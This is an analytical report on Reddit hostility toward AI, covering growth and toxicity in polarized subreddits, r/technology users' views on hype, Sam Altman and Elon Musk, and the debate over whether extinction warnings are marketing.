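Anger at AI itself is easier to find in forums that exist to express it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers 21 "polarized" subreddits, whose purpose is to oppose, support or argue about AI. Fifteen were against AI, four were in favor and two were mixed. The largest, r/antiai, had its first post in March 2025 and received 47,035 posts in the following 15 months. That is about 3,100 a month, compared with the roughly 4,100 a month that Pessianzadeh and colleagues collected from r/technology before filtering.

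Zhang and colleagues measured growth by counting only posts that had body text and had not been deleted or removed. Across the 21 forums, the number rose from 124 in January 2023 to 4,712 in January 2026, a 38-fold increase.

They also had a language model mark each post as toxic or not. They defined a toxic post as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. The toxic share rose from 24.3% in 2023 to 30.3% in 2024. After that it stayed roughly level, between 26.7% and 35.2% in every month. Multiplying the number of posts by the toxic share shows how much each contributed:

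- **January 2023:** 124 × 0.243 ≈ 30 toxic posts, using the average share for 2023.
- **January 2026:** between 4,712 × 0.267 ≈ 1,260 and 4,712 × 0.352 ≈ 1,660.
- **January 2026 with the 2023 share:** 4,712 × 0.243 ≈ 1,145.

Most of the increase in hostility on these forums came from a greater volume of posts rather than from ruder ones. Rudeness is an imperfect measure of how intense the hostility was, because a polite post calling for a ban on image generators doesn't count as toxic.

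The growth figure may overstate the rise in opposition to AI. Zhang and colleagues chose the forums after most of the growth had happened, partly by searching Reddit, so they may have missed forums that were busy in 2023 but had since closed. Some of r/antiai's users may also have moved there from older forums such as r/ArtistHate. The increase is too large for these problems to explain fully, but it doesn't mean that 38 times as many people opposed AI.

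News led to more posts but did not change their tone much. In March 2025, OpenAI added an image generator to GPT-4o, and users made many pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli. Posts on the polarized forums rose by 141% around that time, while the toxic share stayed between 28.4% and 32.1% from February to April.

On the anti-AI forums, 46.5% of toxic posts attacked people who use or defend AI, while 67.2% of those on the pro-AI forums attacked AI's opponents. Toxic posts made up 35.6% of the total on the pro-AI forums and 29.1% on the anti-AI forums, but the difference was not statistically significant when the forums were weighted equally. The toxicity totals for the 21 forums therefore include plenty of hostility from AI's supporters, not just hostility to AI.

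Objections to scraping were clearer on the polarized forums than in the blackout. Zhang and colleagues found 1,678 posts there that discussed a concrete action against AI, and 56% of those actions targeted the collection of data or its use in training. These posts were only about 1% of the total, though the search missed most actions that didn't involve a named tool.

Some anti-AI forums also banned users who supported AI. In 2023 the moderators of one forum announced that they were doing this by hand because the bots that usually did it had broken down. Because these forums exclude one side, they can't be used to measure how Reddit's users are divided over AI.

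Zhang and colleagues considered 39 general forums for comparison, from the list Pessianzadeh and colleagues had used, which included r/technology. They kept r/ChatGPT, r/OpenAI, r/singularity and r/ArtificialInteligence, where 4.4% of posts were toxic. They did not keep r/technology, so neither the 30% nor the 4.4% describes it.

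## What users argued about hype, Altman, Musk and extinction warnings

This section relies on comments, where r/technology's users gave reasons that votes and rules rarely show. The comments come from a Reddit collection on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share AI models and data. The collection's r/technology batch dates almost entirely from 4 and 5 June 2024 and has no scores, usernames or thread titles. The quotes here are from the comments that state an argument about AI most plainly, so they illustrate what users argued but not how common each argument was. Press articles are a poor substitute because journalists who quote "Reddit" on AI may be quoting another subreddit. Money Digest's *'What Could Go Wrong?' Reddit Reacts To Historic 'AI Bubble'*, for example, opens with a comment from r/economicCollapse.

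### Hype

"We don't have AI we have advanced chat bots," one user wrote in the Hugging Face collection. Remarks like this reflect a common argument. Developers train a language model to predict the next fragment of a text, and skeptics infer that the model only imitates its training data and so can't reason or cope with anything new.

The inference is weak because the training task determines which outputs developers reward, but not how the model arrives at them. For example, predicting the last line of a worked calculation is much easier for a system that can calculate. Developers now also train models on whether their answers are correct, which goes beyond imitating text. Some r/technology users knew the technology well. One corrected another for calling an image generator a "language model" and explained that ChatGPT sent image requests to a separate model, DALL-E.

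Complaints about products were more concrete. A singer of traditional music searched Google for a line from a 17th-century folk song, and the AI summary above the results invented lyrics for it. The singer called the feature "worse than useless" and installed a browser extension to hide it. A digital artist in the Hugging Face data estimated that a decent AI picture would take 5 hours of prompting and 15 hours of repairs, enough time to make one from scratch. Another user described a small business preparing to spend $25,000 a year on "a glorified chatbot".

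Users also mocked the head of Zoom, the video-call company, for proposing that AI avatars could attend meetings while workers went to the beach. Several joked that the workers would be unemployed and living on the beach. The claims that AI doesn't work and that it will take people's jobs are compatible if managers overrate it. An employee of a large company complained that executives expected AI to replace the people "actually holding everything together".

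One user replied, "I dont think its hype mate," and pointed to how fast the technology was improving. Another, who worked in machine learning, said they didn't dislike AI but welcomed the opposition to it, because workers who resisted bad conditions during industrialization had won better ones. In a thread about the electricity that AI uses, a user complained that "comments with hyperbole do better".

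The claim about capability can be tested against later results. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5%. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% at its high-effort setting. It was accurate to call agents nearly useless for such work in October 2025, but by Anthropic's figure it no longer was 13 months later. Progress had not stalled, though the model still failed on most of the projects.

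One r/technology user called the dot-com crash "essentially the same plot line", because companies in the 1990s had wanted websites without knowing what to do with them. The comparison doesn't settle whether AI investment is a bubble. The web changed the economy, but many of its early investors lost their money. In *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, Doctorow (2023) argued that AI had all the marks of a technology bubble, but that some bubbles leave something useful behind.

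A company that spends $100 billion on data centers that last five years has to earn $20 billion a year after running costs to get its money back. If competitors offer equally good agents and drive prices down, it may never recover the money, however many freelance projects its agents can complete. Altman had both faith in the technology and doubts about the market. In June 2023 he called AI "wildly overhyped in the short term", according to Fortune (2023).

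### Sam Altman

Altman's conduct gave users reasons for distrust. On 16 May 2023 he told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. The same month he threatened to withdraw OpenAI from the European Union if its planned AI law went too far, then partly took the threat back, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) recounts. He was asking for regulation in general while resisting the most developed AI law then proposed. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, since a person can want licenses for dangerous future systems and think that the EU's rules for existing ones are badly drafted.

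OpenAI's changes of structure were another reason for distrust. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop AI for everyone's benefit. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm with a cap on investors' returns. In December 2024 it proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business, but it dropped that plan the following May. In October 2025 it completed a different restructuring, which removed the cap and left the nonprofit with formal control and about a quarter of the shares. Whatever the legal merits, people who remembered the original promise could reasonably conclude that OpenAI would abandon its commitments once they became expensive to keep.

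On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter with four demands, which an r/technology user copied out for readers who couldn't get past a paywall. The signers wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, create an anonymous channel for reporting risks, allow open criticism, and not punish staff who go public after other routes fail. OpenAI had only just released former employees from agreements like those the signers objected to.

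Between 2015 and 2016, Altman asked Reddit to let him "aggressively scrape" its content, according to the company's co-founder Ohanian (Slashdot's *Reddit Cofounder Had a Bad Feeling About Giving Data To Sam Altman*). Ohanian wanted to refuse but lost the argument to Huffman. He told the story only in late 2025, so it can't explain users' earlier distrust. In an r/technology thread about Reddit's 2024 licensing deal with OpenAI, one user joked that humanity would be finished once an AI wrote "thanks for the gold", a stock reply to a Reddit award (Success' *Everything You Need to Know About the Reddit and OpenAI Collaboration* (2024)).

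### Elon Musk

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for six months. He had registered a company called X.AI in Nevada earlier that month. The press soon reported that he was backing a rival to ChatGPT, and he announced xAI in July, before the six months were over.

Suspicion of Musk's motives was reasonable, because a pause would have held back OpenAI while xAI was getting started. But he didn't technically break the letter's terms, since xAI's first model, released that November, was weaker than GPT-4. He had also been warning about AI since at least 2014, long before he was selling a chatbot.

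Much of the hostility to Musk had nothing to do with AI. The subreddits that banned links to X in January 2025 did so over his alleged Nazi salute. In June 2024, some r/technology users objected to calling a Tesla software fix a "recall", and one reply accused Tesla of playing "fast and loose" with safety in its updates. People who feel this way about Musk will probably dislike Grok, xAI's chatbot, whatever they think of chatbots in general.

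xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, less than a month after the link bans began. In a study of forums devoted to AI products, Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that politics and the identity of the company behind the model shaped how users discussed it. A negative post about Grok-3 may therefore reflect dislike of its owner more than of the model. The problem is probably worse on r/technology, where users had a lot of news about Musk's politics to react to.

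Users hostile to Altman didn't necessarily support Musk, or vice versa. In February 2025 Musk led a $97.4 billion bid for control of OpenAI, but the company's board rejected it. Users who distrusted both men could see the bid as a fight over who would own the technology.

### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority", on a level with preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The signers did not explain how extinction might happen, how likely it was or what anyone should do about it.

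More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the extinction statement, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included the heads of three leading AI companies: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, headed the list. Other signers had written the standard textbooks on AI. Meta's leaders did not sign, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

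Hinton and Altman both signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk, but their outlooks on AI differed. In the University of Rochester's account of the study by Qi and colleagues, co-author Jiebo Luo describes Hinton as "very pessimistic" about AI and Altman as "far more optimistic." Because Altman both warned about AI and promoted it, the statement looked like advertising to many readers.

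### Extinction warnings as marketing

Users who saw the extinction warnings as marketing argued, roughly, that telling people a product could end the world shows them how powerful it is. Frightened governments would then demand licenses, which established companies could afford and newcomers couldn't. These users also argued that the warnings shift attention from the harm AI is already doing to disasters that may never come, and that executives would stop building AI if they believed their own warnings.

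Press critics had made each of these points by the middle of 2023. It is unknown whether r/technology's users took the argument from them or reached it independently, but the critics' versions are fuller than most comments. In March 2023, the technology columnist Brian Merchant wrote that doomsaying "serves your marketing strategy" if you are in Altman's position. The Los Angeles Times' report on the statement, *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023), quoted the line two months later. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, developed the case in an essay for Undark. He knew many of the signers and thought most of them were sincere, but believed that market forces had also shaped the warning. Popular Science headlined its report *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*.

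The idea that warnings of danger advertise a technology's power explains why a company might welcome frightening publicity, but it fits the list of signers poorly. Bengio and many others were academics with no chatbot to sell, and Hinton had left Google that spring to speak freely. Calo answers that researchers also gain when the public thinks their field is momentous. That is true, but it applies to anyone who warns about what they study.

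The companies with the most to sell also mostly avoided extinction warnings, which would be surprising if such warnings helped sell AI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon, and the heads of Meta and Nvidia were dismissive too.

The worry also predates the companies. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about machines that could design better machines and the need to keep them under control. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He was discussing an AI project with Musk within months, so the date is weaker evidence against self-interest than it looks, but it still rules out the idea that he invented the fear to promote ChatGPT.

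**Licenses shut out rivals.** If a license cost $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $1 billion would pay 1% of it, but a startup with revenue of $5 million couldn't operate. This is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to serve its own interests. Alex Kantrowitz, a technology writer, suspected a link between the publicity about AI's dangers and executives' calls for regulation, and pointed out that the Center for AI Safety's funding was opaque. In the Senate, Altman had proposed licenses only for models above a certain level of capability, so a small company wouldn't need one until it was close to catching up with the leaders.

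The companies' later conduct counts against this theory. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans, and let the state sue over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Musk supported the bill, and Anthropic judged that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". An executive who wanted to lock out rivals through licensing is unlikely to have said this. It is still plausible to suspect that companies favor regulation while it is vague and oppose it once someone drafts a bill.

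**Distant risks distract from present harms.** Calo argued that money and attention are finite, and that discussing extinction costs a company far less than fixing biased or error-prone products. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Overall, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

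The experiments are good evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from other concerns. They can't show how legislators divide their time or foundations their grants, the kind of resources Calo was mainly concerned with. A few headlines in a survey are also a much weaker influence than months of news coverage.

**The people who signed the extinction warnings kept building AI.** PC Gamer made this complaint in its headline, *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry*. The usual reply is that a company that stops alone lets less careful competitors take the lead, so only a rule binding on everyone would help. Executives may sincerely believe that, but it is also very convenient for them, because by that reasoning every company can continue whatever the danger.

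None of these points about motive bears directly on whether the danger is real. Let *D* mean that AI poses a serious risk of extinction and *W* that executives warn about it. By Bayes' rule:

P(*D* | *W*) = P(*W* | *D*) P(*D*) / [P(*W* | *D*) P(*D*) + P(*W* | not *D*) P(not *D*)]

If executives would issue the same warning for commercial reasons whether or not the danger is real, P(*W* | *D*) equals P(*W* | not *D*), and the formula reduces to P(*D* | *W*) = P(*D*). A reader who put the risk at 5% before the warning should still put it at 5% afterward. The marketing argument, even if correct, is therefore a reason to ignore executives and look at other evidence. Users who went from "they are selling something" to "there is no danger" drew a conclusion the argument doesn't support.

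### The argument in 2026

The view that extinction warnings are marketing outlasted the period in which r/technology became known for hostility to AI. Kayser-Bril (2026) restated it in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European organization that monitors automated decision-making. He argues that tobacco companies fought regulation by casting doubt on evidence of present harm, whereas AI companies fight it by talking about enormous future harm. He points out that Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, repeated the extinction warning in September 2023 and a few months later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

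That sequence doesn't show that the warning caused the weakening, and the final law included extra duties for developers of the most powerful models. Kayser-Bril also says that no executive who signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause kept to it. This is a fair complaint about Musk's priorities, but the heads of the largest AI companies didn't sign the letter. Kayser-Bril doesn't think that executives planned the strategy in a secret meeting. He thinks it more likely that they noticed the story worked.

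Extinction warnings reached a much wider audience that September. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He anticipated the usual response, writing, "This is not a marketing stunt." He added that executives sounded calmer in the press than in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, and said the company had no plan for controlling superintelligence.

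Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people called Hubinger's post either a blunder or fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. The marketing theory is weak here because Coxon had quit and was accusing both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and because telling investors that a company can't control its future product is unlikely to help sell shares.

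Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. A similar one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had drawn 6.1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes much of the difference to timing, because opposition to data centers had by then made Americans more willing to listen to criticism of AI companies. He also considers an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. Cascades can spread true claims as easily as false ones, so the number of views doesn't show whether Coxon was right.
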